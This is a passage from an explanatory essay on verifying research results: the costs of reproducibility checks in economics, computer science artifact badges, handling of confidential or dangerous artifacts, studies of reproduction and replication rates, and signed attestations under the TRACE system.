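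The case for sharing is convincing, even though two of the three authors disclose that they founded an agency that would benefit from it. The exact figures are less reliable, especially for restricted data. The authors say it is almost impossible to put a fair price on a partnership with a centre like CASD. The result also depends heavily on the number of datasets, and with 200 restricted datasets instead of 50, their formula gives about €725 per paper. The formula assumes that a team pays for access to a dataset only once, whereas CASD now charges €2,000 for every certification after a project's first. The average of $330 includes many papers with public data, and a check on confidential data can cost several times as much.

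The estimate of ten hours per paper is about twice what Vilhuber reported for his lab at Cornell in 2019. Colliard and colleagues think this is because cascad gets more papers with confidential data and because many authors don't follow its guidelines very well. Better preparation by authors would therefore reduce the time needed, as would code that generates the tables automatically.

### Why journals check too little

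Even at $365 a paper, checking every paper in the top five economics journals and the American Economic Association's other research journals would cost only about $221,000 a year, close to the salary of one full professor. In *The Economics of Computational Reproducibility*, Hurlin, Colliard and Pérignon (2024) blame three market failures for the fact that few journals do such checks.

Colliard and colleagues describe a "competitive bottleneck" in a model of two journals that compete for both authors and readers. An author can publish a paper in only one journal, but a reader can subscribe to both, so the journals compete much harder for authors. Reproducibility is a burden for authors because they have to clean up their code, they give rivals a head start on follow-up papers, and they make their mistakes easier to find. A journal can therefore attract authors by asking less of them, and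 it won't lose its readers to the other journal because they can read both. Both journals end up with lower standards than would be best for their readers, even though each journal in the model wants as many readers as possible. The problem gets smaller as authors see the journals as less interchangeable.

The history of finance and economics fits this explanation. In 2010 the three leading finance journals considered stricter rules on reproducibility but never adopted them, partly for fear of losing the best papers to economics journals. The *American Economic Review* was able to require data and code in 2004, and later to verify them, because authors badly wanted to publish there.

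The authors also tested whether strict rules would deter the best researchers, as some editors fear. The *Journal of Financial Economics* had long encouraged authors to share code and data without requiring it. Of 1,347 papers published there between 2010 and 2020, only 67 had code or data on the journal's website, but senior and highly cited authors were about as likely to share as others. This offers editors limited reassurance, because sharing was optional and some authors might still go elsewhere if it became compulsory.

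Another market failure is that reproducibility is a public good. Once somebody has paid to check the pay gap paper, every other economist can rely on the result for free, so each has a reason to let someone else pay. The last market failure is that the journal has no reason to take into account the benefits to people outside academia. For example, a government that uses the paper to design a policy gains from knowing that the code produces the 12.4.

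### Who should pay

Colliard and colleagues calculate what different groups would have to pay for checks at the American Economic Association's journals. If only authors with accepted papers paid, their fee would rise from $200 to $565. If everyone who submits a paper shared the cost, the fee would rise by about $26, since the journals accept only 7% of submissions. If readers paid, subscription and licence fees would have to rise by about 2%. The last two options look affordable, and *Management Science* already charges three times that $26 increase per submission.

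Pérignon proposes that journals and research funders share the cost of compulsory checks, with funders contributing because the benefits go well beyond the journal. He thinks authors who want a certificate before submission should pay for it themselves, because certification helps them find mistakes before anyone else does, notice steps they forgot to write down, and reassure co-authors who don't have the time or skill to check each other's work.

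These benefits will probably not create much demand. Papers usually change during peer review, so a journal that runs its own checks still has to check a certified paper again before publication, although Pérignon expects certification to make this faster. At a journal that doesn't check, the certificate helps the author only if the editor cares about it. Voluntary certification therefore works best for authors who are already careful. To reach the others, a journal, a funder or a data provider would have to require it.

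## Artifact evaluation committees and their badges

Most computer science conferences also let authors choose whether to have their artifacts (software, data and other materials) checked, but a committee of volunteers does the checking instead of a paid agency. Papers that pass usually display their badges on the first page.

The first artifact evaluation committee served ESEC/FSE, a software engineering conference, in 2011. Andreas Zeller, who chaired the programme, asked Carlo Ghezzi and Shriram Krishnamurthi to run it. In *Artifact Evaluation for Software Conferences*, Krishnamurthi called it ironic that a field centred on software did not evaluate software when it reviewed papers. He thought this omission allowed sloppiness and, in extreme cases, dishonesty, and that it penalised people who took the trouble to build and test their ideas. Computer security conferences followed in 2017,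 when WiSec and ACSAC set up committees, according to Tucker, Kalgutkar and colleagues (2025).

### From submission to badge

Suppose a team has written a tool that finds bugs in programs. They tested it on a bank's payment software. The bank's engineers already knew of 100 bugs in the software, and the team's paper reports that the tool found 83 of them. The bank let the team use its code but not publish it.

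After a conference accepts a paper, the authors choose which badges to apply for. They submit the tool with instructions, a list of the paper's claims, and an explanation of how to check each one. The reviewers are mostly graduate students and early-career researchers who nominate themselves. *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys* (D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at a large computer systems conference, where each artifact typically gets three or four reviewers and each reviewer handles one to three artifacts.

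The reviewers start with a trial run, which conferences call "kicking the tires". They install the tool and run it on a small example, which should take about half an hour. If something breaks, the authors can fix it. At POPL, a programming languages conference, problems at this stage don't count against the artifact. In the full review, the reviewers go through the claims one by one, rerun the experiments and compare the output with the paper. Then they discuss the artifact and agree on a badge. EuroSys gave reviewers 60 days for the whole process in 2021 and about 20 in 2025.

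Reviewers can ask the authors for help through the submission website during much of the process. They know who the authors are but stay anonymous themselves. The American Economic Association forbids almost all contact between reviewers and authors, because readers will have only the package to work from. Conferences are friendlier. POPL told its 2024 reviewers that their goal was "not necessarily to find flaws", and it aimed to accept nearly every artifact. Help from the authors does less harm if they put every repair into the package, but an answer given in a message may never be added to the instructions that later readers get. POPL recommends submitting a link whose contents the authors can update.

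Few artifacts fail evaluation. At OOPSLA, another programming conference, only eight of the 81 artifacts submitted in 2023 got no badge, according to the chairs' report published with that year's *Call for Artifacts*. Common problems among these eight were unclear instructions and a lack of small examples to run. A missing badge is therefore weak evidence against a paper, since its authors may not have applied for one. At EuroSys, about half of all accepted papers now have their results confirmed.

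### Five badges and a swap of names

Most of these conferences use badges defined by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computer scientists. ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, spells out the current definitions:

| Badge | What it means |
|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The artifacts are in a public archive that plans to keep them permanently and gives them a lasting identifier (a DOI). Nobody needs to have tested them. |
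| Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | The artifacts are documented, relevant to the paper's main results and as complete as is reasonable. The programs run, the data are usable, and there is appropriate evidence of verification and validation. |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable | The artifacts meet all the requirements for Functional. They are also documented and structured so carefully that others can use them for new purposes, and they follow the norms of their field. |
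| Results Validated – Reproduced | People other than the authors obtained the main results in a subsequent study, partly with the authors' artifacts. |
| Results Validated – Replicated | People other than the authors obtained the main results independently, without the authors' artifacts. |

A paper can have either the Functional or the Reusable badge, but not both. Committees can't normally award the Replicated badge, because they work with what the authors send them. According to ETAPS, even the Reproduced badge requires "a subsequent study", which may be more than a committee can manage in a few weeks.

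ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the association swapped the names of the last two badges to match usage in other sciences, on the advice of a standards organisation. The new meanings apply to badges issued from 15 May 2020, and ACM did not change earlier ones. A "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 therefore means that someone reran the authors' own artifacts, which ACM now calls reproducing the results. Badges now show which version of the definitions applies. The 2022 instructions of CC, a conference on compilers, still use "replicated" in both the old and new senses, a few lines apart.

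The Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium (PETS), which publishes its papers in the journal PoPETs, generally accepts a number as reproduced if the reviewers get within 5% of it. For the bug-finding tool, anything from 79 to 87 bugs would pass. A rerun of the pay gap paper that gave 11.9% instead of 12.4% would also pass, though an economics data editor would want the difference explained. Computer scientists have some reason to be more tolerant, because many of their results are measurements of speed, and D'Elia and colleagues point out that even room temperature can change how fast a processor runs. That reason does not apply to a tool that should find the same bugs every time. PoPETs reviewers have room for judgement and could reasonably be stricter with a result that involves no timing or chance.

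D'Elia and colleagues also complain that ACM's definitions describe the badges without saying precisely how to earn them, so authors and reviewers disagree about the criteria. Some conferences have written their own checklists. The checklists in ACM CAIS's *Badges* require more than output that matches the paper. Among other things, each experiment needs a documented script, so that researchers can see how it relates to the claim.

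### A badge for a tool tested on private code

A paper can earn Results Reproduced even if its artifacts never become public. For this badge, CC requires only that the reviewers have access to the artifacts. ACM CAIS has a combination of badges, Functional and Reproduced without Available, for artifacts that authors cannot release. The meaning of such a badge for the bug-finding tool depends on what the reviewers were able to see.

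POPL's reviewers may not publicise any part of an artifact or keep any part after the review, so authors are free to include proprietary programs and data. If the bank agreed, the reviewers could run the tool on the payment software and count the bugs. This would test the figure of 83 bugs, although the bank's code would reach the reviewers through the authors, who could have altered it. POPL did not offer the Results Reproduced badge in 2024, but the paper could have earned the Functional badge, which POPL awarded only if the results of a run were consistent with the paper's claims.

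The bank might well refuse. POPL's ban is an instruction to volunteers whose names the authors don't know, so the bank could hardly sign the kind of non-disclosure agreement with them that eBay signed with Vilhuber. CC and EuroSys also let reviewers log in to the authors' own machine, which would keep the code where it is but make the reviewers depend on a machine the authors control.

Under OOPSLA's *Call for Artifacts* for 2026, authors who legally cannot show their test material even to reviewers should include whatever public benchmarks they used. If all the data behind a major claim are private, they should supply other data instead. In 2023, the conference warned that it would reject a working tool if its benchmarks were left out because they were closed-source. The team could instead run the tool on open-source programs with known bugs and report how many it finds, for example 71 out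 of 100, and the reviewers would then confirm that number.

This is more useful than the invented records that some economics journals accept, because the tool has to find real bugs in real programs. For a reader who wants to use the tool, the 71 may matter more than the 83, since it comes from code that anyone can inspect. But it is a different result, and the authors may choose substitute programs that suit the tool.

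It is less clear which badge a paper should get when its test data is private. After the 2023 round, OOPSLA's chairs recommended adding a Results Reproduced badge for artifacts that fully support their papers, and OOPSLA offered it in 2024. But the 2026 rules list private test data as an acceptable reason for not meeting that badge's ideal, so they seem to allow a paper to carry the badge even if no reviewer has checked its main number.

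PoPETs would have the team divide the experiment into stages. Reviewers must be able to run every stage, if necessary in simplified form or on dummy data, and the authors should supply the real output of any stage that reviewers cannot run in full. The team could write a small program with a few deliberate bugs to show that the tool works. They could also provide the tool's actual list of warnings about the bank's software, if the bank allowed it, and the script that compares this list with the 100 known bugs. Reviewers would then know that the tool runs and that the list includes 83 of the known bugs, but not whether the tool produced the list.

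For studies of people or websites, PoPETs asks authors for anonymised raw data, or for dummy or synthetic data if law, privacy or ethics forbids that. The 2025 rules in secartifacts' *Badges* called for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Pseudonymisation offers weaker protection than anonymisation because a code can still stand for one identifiable person. Dummy data should be enough for the Functional badge, but they cannot reproduce a number from real data to within 5%. PoPETs nevertheless mentions them in its advice on how such studies can earn both Functional and Reproduced.

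The 2027 artifact evaluation committee of the security conference IEEE S&P accepts artifacts that will become public later but does not evaluate proprietary ones that never will. In 2026, the conference reserved the right to refuse badges if the public version of an artifact contained much less than the reviewed one and was no longer meaningful by itself. These rules make the badges easier to interpret, because readers can expect to get what the reviewers had. However, they exclude papers on private material, which readers are least able to check for themselves.

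At the other conferences, the badge doesn't show which of these checks took place. "Results Reproduced" looks the same whether the reviewers ran the tool on the bank's software or on open-source substitutes. A certificate from cascad comes with a report that lists every table checked, while a badged paper usually has at most a short appendix written by its authors. Conferences could fix much of this by printing one line next to the badge to identify the data the reviewers used.

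### Dangerous artifacts

Security researchers also produce artifacts that could help an attacker, such as programs that exploit a flaw nobody has fixed yet. The authors may be free to publish these artifacts, but doing so puts other people at risk.

USENIX, which runs one of the main security conferences, made public artifacts a condition of acceptance for 2026 unless authors had a good reason to withhold them, which can include ethical concerns. Authors must justify the exception in detail when they submit the paper, and if the referees disagree, they must share the artifact or the conference rejects the paper. Authors who withhold sensitive material must still publish everything else, or they lose their acceptance. For the sensitive material, USENIX recommends a restricted deposit in an archive such as Zenodo, which stores the files permanently but gives them only to people whose requests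 are approved.

Artifacts too dangerous to publish can still earn the Functional and Results Reproduced badges. At least two committee members review each artifact, and USENIX tells them to treat it as confidential and keep nothing afterwards. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for the 2027 conference, names "adversarial risk" and harm to study subjects as possible reasons not to publish an artifact. USENIX asks authors to show such artifacts privately to the paper's referees if at all possible. PoPETs has a similar exception for cases where release could endanger someone.

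IEEE S&P's delayed release works well for software flaws, because an exploit is much less useful to attackers once users have installed the manufacturer's fix. It would not help with material that stays dangerous, such as instructions for making a pathogen more harmful.

Confidentiality also depends on the same instructions that protect trade secrets. These committees are large. The published list for IEEE S&P's 2027 conference has nearly 90 names from universities and companies around the world. EuroSys reviewers may use their own computers. CASD is much stricter, since a government committee approves each user and the data never leave the building's servers. Trusting volunteers is probably reasonable for an exploit that will be public in three months, but it would not be for anything whose leak could kill many people.

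Running an artifact can also be risky for the reviewer. POPL and OOPSLA ask authors to flag any artifact that performs malicious operations by design, so reviewers can take precautions. Rani (2026) argues that the committees check whether an artifact works but largely overlook accidental security weaknesses that could harm later users, although other researchers often assume that a published artifact is safe.

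### Whether badged artifacts still work later

A badge records an evaluation done over a few weeks around publication. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tested how useful badged artifacts are to later users. They used 97 artifacts from PETS and ACSAC, some from 2020 and some from a recent year. Reviewers had confirmed the results of all 97.

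The researchers tried to find, install and run each artifact from its published instructions. They did not contact the authors. When something failed, they looked for a solution with web searches and AI chatbots, and they generally gave up after an hour. Ballon, in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, an article from the institute where they work, gives the numbers at each step:

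| Step | Artifacts left |
|---|---|
| Had a badge for reproduced results | 97 |
| Could be found and had all essential parts | 85 |
| Needed only widely available hardware and software | 62 |
| Ran within an hour | 43 |
| Took less than ten minutes of active work | 23 |

Fewer than half of the artifacts ran, and about a quarter were easy to use. Three that had worked for the reviewers were unusable four months later. Software usually depends on other software, and an update to any of it can break a program that hasn't changed. The artifacts also came in many formats, and 38% combined more than one packaging method.

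These figures show that a badge is poor evidence that a reader can repeat the check alone, but they don't show that the badges were undeserved. The 23 artifacts that needed special equipment may have run well for reviewers who had it, and committees get weeks rather than an hour, with the authors available to help. The study did not check whether the 43 working artifacts still gave the published results, so the share of papers that a reader could reproduce today might be lower than 44%, or higher for a reader who spent more time.

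In *Living Artifacts*, Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) propose that researchers maintain artifacts after publication, as open-source programmers do with their software. The published version would stay in the archive, and others could adapt newer versions to changing systems. This would help with public code but would do little for the bug-finding tool's result on the bank's software, since volunteers cannot maintain an experiment whose data they are not allowed to see.

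When an artifact is private, the badge may also be the only record of the check, because the rules require a POPL reviewer who ran the tool on the bank's code to delete everything afterward. CASD, by contrast, archives a copy in case of a dispute. OOPSLA's 2023 rules included an easier, partial remedy. They had authors submit a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the artifact's files. If the conference published the hash, the authors could later prove that a file they had kept was the one the reviewers had seen. USENIX's restricted deposits go further because the archive keeps the file itself, but the authors can still decide who gets access.

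## What a certificate establishes and what it leaves open

A verifier who certifies the pay gap paper confirms only that the economist's code, run on the tax records, gives the 12.4% printed in the paper. The certificate applies to the draft, code and data extract that the verifier had, and only to the tables and figures that the verifier compared.

What a certificate establishes is narrow, but it rules out common accidents such as a typing error or a table pasted from an older run. If the verifier started from the raw records, it also rules out an undocumented correction by hand.

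Any further claim about the 12.4 needs other evidence. Every certified table can match to the last decimal even if somebody invented the records, the program has a bug, the comparison makes little sense, the economist left out less interesting results, or the gap exists in only one country.

### How often the numbers come out again

The value of a rerun depends on how often papers fail one. The broadest recent measurement comes from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) took a stratified random sample of 600 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. Data were available for 144 papers (24.0%), either publicly or on request. For 38 others, the team rebuilt the dataset from its original sources.

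The team then assessed 143 of these 182 papers. It rated 53.6% as precisely reproducible, meaning that every statistic it checked for a claim, such as the sample size and the size of the effect, matched the published value. For 73.5%, the results were at least approximately reproduced, within 15% of the original effect or 0.05 of the original *p*-value (a measure of how easily chance alone could produce such a result). If a paper had several claims, each counted as a fraction of a paper, so that papers with many claims did not dominate the results.

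The success rate depended heavily on what the analysts had to work with. Miske and colleagues give the breakdown in their accepted manuscript, which covers 145 papers instead of the final 143:

| What the analysts had | Papers (rounded) | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 83 | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| The authors' data only | 22 | 43.2% | 72.9% |
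| Only the original sources of the data | 40 | 11.0% | 38.1% |

Only the top row resembles the work of cascad or the lab at Cornell. In the other two rows, analysts had to write their own code from the description in the paper, so a mismatch could mean that the authors made a mistake or described their method badly. The headline figure of 53.6% therefore probably understates how often authors' own code reproduces their numbers, at least among authors willing to share it. The other 457 papers in the sample were not tested. An outsider could confirm 17.5% of all 600 papers at least approximately.

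Researchers who share their data may also be more careful. The finance experiment behind cascad's certificate 211 avoided this selection bias by requiring every team to hand in its code. The teams answered six questions using a proprietary record of 720 million trades from the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse. When cascad reran the code of 168 teams on the same raw data, it exactly reproduced 52% of more than 1,000 answers (Pérignon, Akmansoy and colleagues, 2022, *Computational Reproducibility in Finance*).

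These were short papers written for an experiment, and the teams might have taken more trouble over a journal article. Even so, an editor would probably find it hard to guess which papers need a rerun. Senior researchers did no better than junior ones, and the papers that peer reviewers liked best were no more reproducible than the rest. Coding skill and effort did help. The researchers were strongly overconfident that their own results would reproduce.

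The highest rate comes from journals that already have strict rules. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) covers 110 articles from 2022 and 2023, 79 in economics and 31 in political science. All twelve journals required authors to publish their data and code, and most had a data editor. Independent teams reproduced more than 85% of the claims. They fixed broken file paths and installed missing software, and did not count these problems as failures. The sample was not random, and the researchers warn that their rate might be an optimistic upper bound.

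These two studies, both published in *Nature* in April 2026, provide little evidence about restricted data. Brodeur and colleagues' selection method favoured articles with public data. SCORE found 11 papers, all in economics, whose authors declared their data restricted. It counted them as unavailable and did not apply for access. So it is unclear whether papers that use tax or hospital records reproduce more or less often than others. A secure data centre keeps the data and software in one place, which should help, but authors also know that few outsiders will check their work. The finance experiment did use proprietary data, though the exchange had agreed in advance to give everyone the same file.

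Verifiers also make mistakes. In 62 cases, more than one SCORE team tried to reproduce the same claim, and in 21 of those the teams' results fell into different grades. SCORE kept the result closest to the original, which slightly inflates its overall rate. *The reliability of replications*, an experiment in which 85 teams tried to regenerate the numbers of one published study, names differences in how researchers process data as one possible cause of such disagreement. These differences matter less when the verifier runs the authors' own code, but software versions can still change a result. A failed rerun is therefore a reason to look for the cause, but it doesn't by itself mean that the finding is wrong.

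### Genuine data

An economist and a verifier can both work honestly and still be misled by fabricated data. Suppose a charity hires a survey firm to ask 3,000 farmers about their harvests before and after they tried a new seed. Some of the firm's interviewers skip the visits and make up the answers. An economist analyses the file and finds that harvests rose by 20%. A verifier receives the same file directly from the firm, runs the economist's code and also gets 20%.

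This check has every safeguard that journals and agencies have developed. The verifier is independent, the data did not pass through the author's hands, and the code is complete. The certificate is correct even though some of the harvest data are made up. Someone would have to telephone a sample of the farmers to find that out, much as the reviewers in the Surgisphere case would have had to call the hospitals.

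Tax records are a better starting point, because a government collected them for its own purposes and punishes people who lie on their returns. They can still be inaccurate. If waiters declare less of their income than cleaners do, and a larger share of waiters are men, the true pay gap is wider than 12.4%. The tax authority can confirm that the records are its own, but not that taxpayers reported their income truthfully.

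### Errors in code that runs perfectly

The pay gap paper says that it compares women with men of the same age and occupation. Suppose the tax authority changed its occupation codes one year, and the economist's program, unable to read the new ones, put everybody into a single category without reporting an error. The program would then compare women with men of the same age, regardless of occupation. It would still print 12.4 on every run, and the table would match the one in the paper.

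Errors of this kind are common even in leading journals. Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about 25% of the studies they examined, excluding trivial problems such as missing software. Some datasets contained many duplicated observations. In other cases, the authors had mislabelled the main treatment variable, which records who received the treatment being studied, for many or even all observations. Some programs used a different statistical model from the one in the article. Not all of these errors affected the conclusions.

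The true share is probably higher, because only about 30% of the articles came with raw data and the code that cleaned them. The teams could not inspect the early steps of the other 70%, where a mistake like the one with the occupation codes would occur. Some teams also rewrote the analysis in different statistical software. In 23 such attempts they found major differences for three studies and minor ones for ten.

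Most of the twelve journals had a data editor responsible for checking reproducibility before publication, so a fair number of the faulty programs had presumably passed a rerun. (Vilhuber is one of Brodeur and colleagues.)

The 85% is a share of claims, according to the article's abstract, and the 25% is a share of whole studies, so the difference of 60% is not the share of this research that is both reproducible and free of coding errors. One article may make twenty claims and have an error that affects only one of them. The groups also overlap to an unknown extent, since a claim that rests on a coding error can still reproduce.

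A verifier who reads the code alongside the paper might find such a bug, but this is different work from comparing tables. The teams in this project spent an average of 13 active days on each article, including their robustness checks, compared with cascad's ten hours.

### Correct calculations, doubtful analysis

A program may do exactly what the paper describes and still measure the wrong thing. If employers rarely promote women into the best-paid occupations, comparing women only with men in the same occupation leaves out part of what most people mean by a pay gap. The 12.4% would correctly measure the gap within occupations but would be a poor measure of the overall gap. Referees, not the verifier, decide which gap the paper needs to measure.

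Often the answer depends on who does the analysis, even when no choice is plainly wrong. The finance experiment, reported in *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), compared the estimates of 164 teams that had the same trading data. One of the six questions was whether the market had become more efficient between 2002 and 2018, meaning roughly whether its price movements had become harder to predict. The median team found a decline of 1.1% a year, but the middle half of the estimates spanned 6.7 percentage points, and the middle 80% spanned 27.3 points. One team reported an annual increase of 74,491%.

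The ordinary statistical uncertainty in a typical team's estimate was smaller. On its own, it would have spread the middle half of estimates over about 3.4 points, so one team's margin of error left out most of the uncertainty. Much of it came from reasonable decisions that the question left open. Teams that compared price movements over seconds with movements over minutes tended to find that efficiency had fallen, while some that compared days with months found that it had risen. The teams agreed more on questions that involved fewer decisions, such as how the share of trading done for clients had changed.

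cascad could have given its top grade to two teams with opposite answers. Still, reproducibility was not irrelevant. Menkveld and colleagues found that estimates differed less among teams with more reproducible work: an increase of one standard deviation in cascad's score went with a 25% narrower range. This fits the finding of Pérignon and colleagues that extreme results were less likely to reproduce, although both papers analyse the same experiment and so are not independent evidence. The likeliest explanation is that careless teams both lose track of their code and produce odd numbers. A successful rerun is then a weak sign of general care. It can't tell anyone which of the careful answers is right.

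Two other projects tested published work in a similar way. Brodeur and colleagues let their teams make other reasonable choices, such as excluding outliers or adding control variables. Of the estimates that were originally statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance by the usual 5% standard), 72% remained significant and kept the same direction. That share was only 45% when teams changed how they measured the outcome. More experienced teams found lower rates, so 72% may be too high. But the median effect in the reanalyses was 99% as large as the published one, so the new effects were not systematically smaller.

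*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, another 2026 study, reported a much lower figure. For each of 100 published studies, at least five researchers independently reanalysed the data behind one claim, and 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result within a set tolerance. The two percentages measure different things. An effect that shrinks by half but remains significant would pass the first test and probably fail the second. The reanalysts also had to devise their own approach, whereas the teams in the other project generally started from the authors' analysis and changed parts of it.

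### Results chosen from many

The economist may have tried a dozen versions of the pay gap analysis, found gaps ranging from 8% to 15%, and reported one of the more striking ones. The deposited program contains only the version in the paper. Its code is correct, its method is defensible, and the verifier gets the same 12.4%. But a reader who knew about the other versions would treat that figure with much more caution.

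The author may not have meant to mislead. People often stop looking for problems once a result seems right, and journals may prefer striking papers. In either case, the replication package does not include the discarded versions, so the verifier cannot see them.

Selection can be detected by looking at thousands of results together. Researchers commonly divide an estimate by its standard error to get a *t*-statistic, and call the result significant if this is above 1.96. Without selection, there is no reason for results to cluster just above that value. Brodeur and colleagues found a clear cluster there in the published articles, which they regard as strong evidence of publication bias. They found no such cluster in the reanalyses, whose authors had much less reason to care whether a result was significant. Of the published test results, 53% were significant, compared with 43% of the reanalysed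 ones.

This is not evidence about any particular article. An estimate with a *t*-statistic of 2.0 may be the only one its author calculated or the best of twelve attempts, and a verifier with one package and perhaps ten hours cannot tell which.

### The same claim on new data

Research on data sharing provides a real example of the last gap. The psychologists Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar reported in 2011 that papers whose authors were less willing to share their data contained more statistical inconsistencies, such as a *p*-value that does not fit the other figures reported with it. The finding is plausible and appealing to anyone who favours open data.

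*Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* tested the 2011 paper in all three ways. The original results reproduced, and they held in most alternative analyses of the same data. Results from a different set of psychology papers did not support the original conclusion. The 2011 paper would still have deserved a certificate and a good mark for robustness.

Findings often fail to replicate in new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), another part of SCORE, reports tests of 274 claims from 164 papers on data that the original studies had not used. Most of these replications were large enough to almost always detect an effect of the original size. Counting each paper once, 49.3% replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. The median effect was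 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one).

The replication rate also depends on what counts as success. Thirteen ways of judging the replications gave rates between 28.6% and 74.8%. A claim can fail to replicate because the new study differed in an important way or because circumstances have changed. For example, estimates of a 12.4% pay gap in one country and a 6% gap in its neighbour may both be correct.

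Brodeur and colleagues found that new data agreed with the old far more often. When their teams added new data, such as a more recent wave of the same survey, 87% of the significant estimates held up. This is a much less demanding test than repeating a psychology experiment with new participants, and the percentage is a share of estimates rather than papers.

### Does a certificate invite too much trust?

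One objection to certification is that few readers will go through a list of what the verifier did not check. Most will see a badge on the first page, or cascad's top grade, "Perfectly reproducible", and take it as a general seal of quality. A minister's adviser who reads that an independent agency has certified the 12.4% may well believe that the agency agrees with the figure.

There seems to be no direct test of whether readers make this mistake. The finance experiment gives some reason to expect it, because even specialists overestimated the reproducibility of their own work. Menkveld and colleagues also offered the teams a reward for accurately predicting how widely all the estimates would vary, and most predicted too little variation. If people who have just done the analysis underestimate how much the results depend on their choices, an adviser reading a certificate will probably do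 so too.

Working with replication packages seems to increase trust. More than 40% of the people who reproduced articles for Brodeur and colleagues said they had become more optimistic about their discipline, and about 5% said they had become more pessimistic. But they had better grounds for confidence than someone who only sees a badge, because they had spent days with the code and had themselves found the errors in a quarter of the studies.

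Supporters of certification reply that it removes one common failure for a few hundred dollars, a small sum for a paper that may have taken years. Pérignon puts the success rates of earlier reproducibility studies in economics and finance at between 14% and 52%. He adds that authors can correct a mistake without penalty before publication, whereas afterwards other researchers have to work out whether it was honest or a sign of misconduct.

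The claim about cost is sound, but the evidence that checks improve published papers is limited. In an exploratory comparison, Miske and colleagues found precise reproducibility of 40.3% among papers from journals without any relevant policy, 70.5% where journals required authors to share data, 71.9% where they required data and code, and 65.0% where they also checked reproducibility themselves. Journals that did their own checks therefore did no better than those that only required the files. This is weak evidence against checking, because only two of the 62 journals did it even in 2018, the last year of the sample, but it doesn't support checking either. Fields also differ in their policies and habits, so it is hard to attribute the differences in reproducibility to any policy.

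Data editors have more clearly improved the materials that authors submit. In the journals studied by Brodeur and colleagues, the share of papers with a replication package rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021–2023. At journals that appointed a data editor during this period, much of the improvement came within a year of the appointment.

On balance, the objection is a reason to make certificates more informative, not to stop doing the checks. Most people already assume that authors report their numbers correctly, so without the checks readers would trust the same papers with even less reason. Besides naming the source of the data, a verifier could state next to the grade whether anyone compared the code with the method described in the paper.

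The objection is stronger for restricted data. When the data are public, other researchers can still find what the verifier missed, as the teams did with the duplicated observations and mislabelled variables. Hardly anyone can do this with the tax records, so it would make sense for the verifier to spend more than ten hours on such papers and to read the code as well as run it.

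## Certifying the original run instead of repeating it

Verifiers who want to rerun a paper on restricted data often can't get the data. In 2025, Vilhuber's team had no private access to the data for about 131 papers. The alternative is to run the author's code once on a computer the author doesn't control, and to sign a record, called an *attestation*, of which code ran on which inputs and what came out. Readers can then check the attestation instead of repeating the run.

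### What readers can't tell from a certificate

TRACE (short for Transparency Certified) is a set of rules and software for making such records in the social sciences. Researchers at the University of Illinois, Cornell and the University of North Carolina developed it, Vilhuber among them.

He complains that readers of an ordinary certificate can't tell whether the authors helped with the check, whether the computer was online, whether a database changed between the authors' run and the verifier's, or whether the verifier altered the code, deliberately or by accident. For example, if the pay gap paper's program downloads a list of occupations from a website, it may give 12.4 today and a different number next year.

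Some verifiers do write these things down, so the complaint is slightly too harsh. The American Economic Association asks outside replicators to report any contact with the author. Under the World Bank's *PRWP Reproducibility Protocol*, reviewers log their emails with authors and track their own changes to the code. But these notes are mainly for the verifier's own use. According to Vilhuber, the World Bank's public certificate describes its procedure in ordinary prose. Code Ocean, a platform for running research code, refers readers to an FAQ page. Readers cannot check either description.

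### A restricted-data project under TRACE

TRACE's *Federal Research Data Centers* describes how signed records could work at the secure sites where US statistical agencies let researchers use confidential data. The system it describes is not running. Suppose the economist's 12.4% pay gap came from these agencies' records of employers and workers.

The centre first gives the data file a permanent public identifier, which its datasets currently lack. The economist writes and tests the code as usual, then submits the final version to a special queue. The system copies the code to a separate area that the economist can't reach and gives the program read-only access to the data.

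The system lists every file with its hash, or digital fingerprint, before the program starts and again after it finishes. If nothing else could write to the area holding these files, a table that appears only on the second list must have come from the run. In *TROV*, Li, McPhillips and colleagues (2025) require every TRACE system to make this comparison. They expect most projects to record a long analysis as several shorter steps, because the lists show only which files a result could have used, and shorter steps leave fewer possibilities.

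Because the raw table may reveal something about individual workers or companies, the centres ask researchers to merge cells, suppress numbers or add noise. The agency's reviewers then check the output and may change it further before releasing it. After this review, the system makes a third list.

| Stage | Main files on the list | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Confidential records, code | The centre and the economist |
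| After the run | The same, plus the raw table | The centre and the economist |
| After the disclosure review | Code and table, both cleaned if necessary | Everyone |

TRACE's *Sample implementation* uses the same three stages for confidential projects and releases only the files from the last stage. The centre adds a description of each processing step, signs the whole record with a private key, and gets a signed timestamp from an outside service.

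A reader can now make several checks without seeing the data. A valid signature proves that a particular system signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, as TRACE's *Conceptual Model* explains. The reader has to confirm from another source that the key belongs to the centre, because a forger could sign a package with their own key and, as TRACE's *TRO Packages* warns, a package alone cannot prove who signed it. The reader then computes the hashes of the downloaded code and table, compares them with the signed list, and looks for the 12.4 in the table.

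Another researcher who later gets access to the confidential records can use the hash to check whether their file is the same as the original. In the French customs case, where cascad's extract differed slightly from the author's, a hash would have shown immediately that the files were not identical, though not how they differed.

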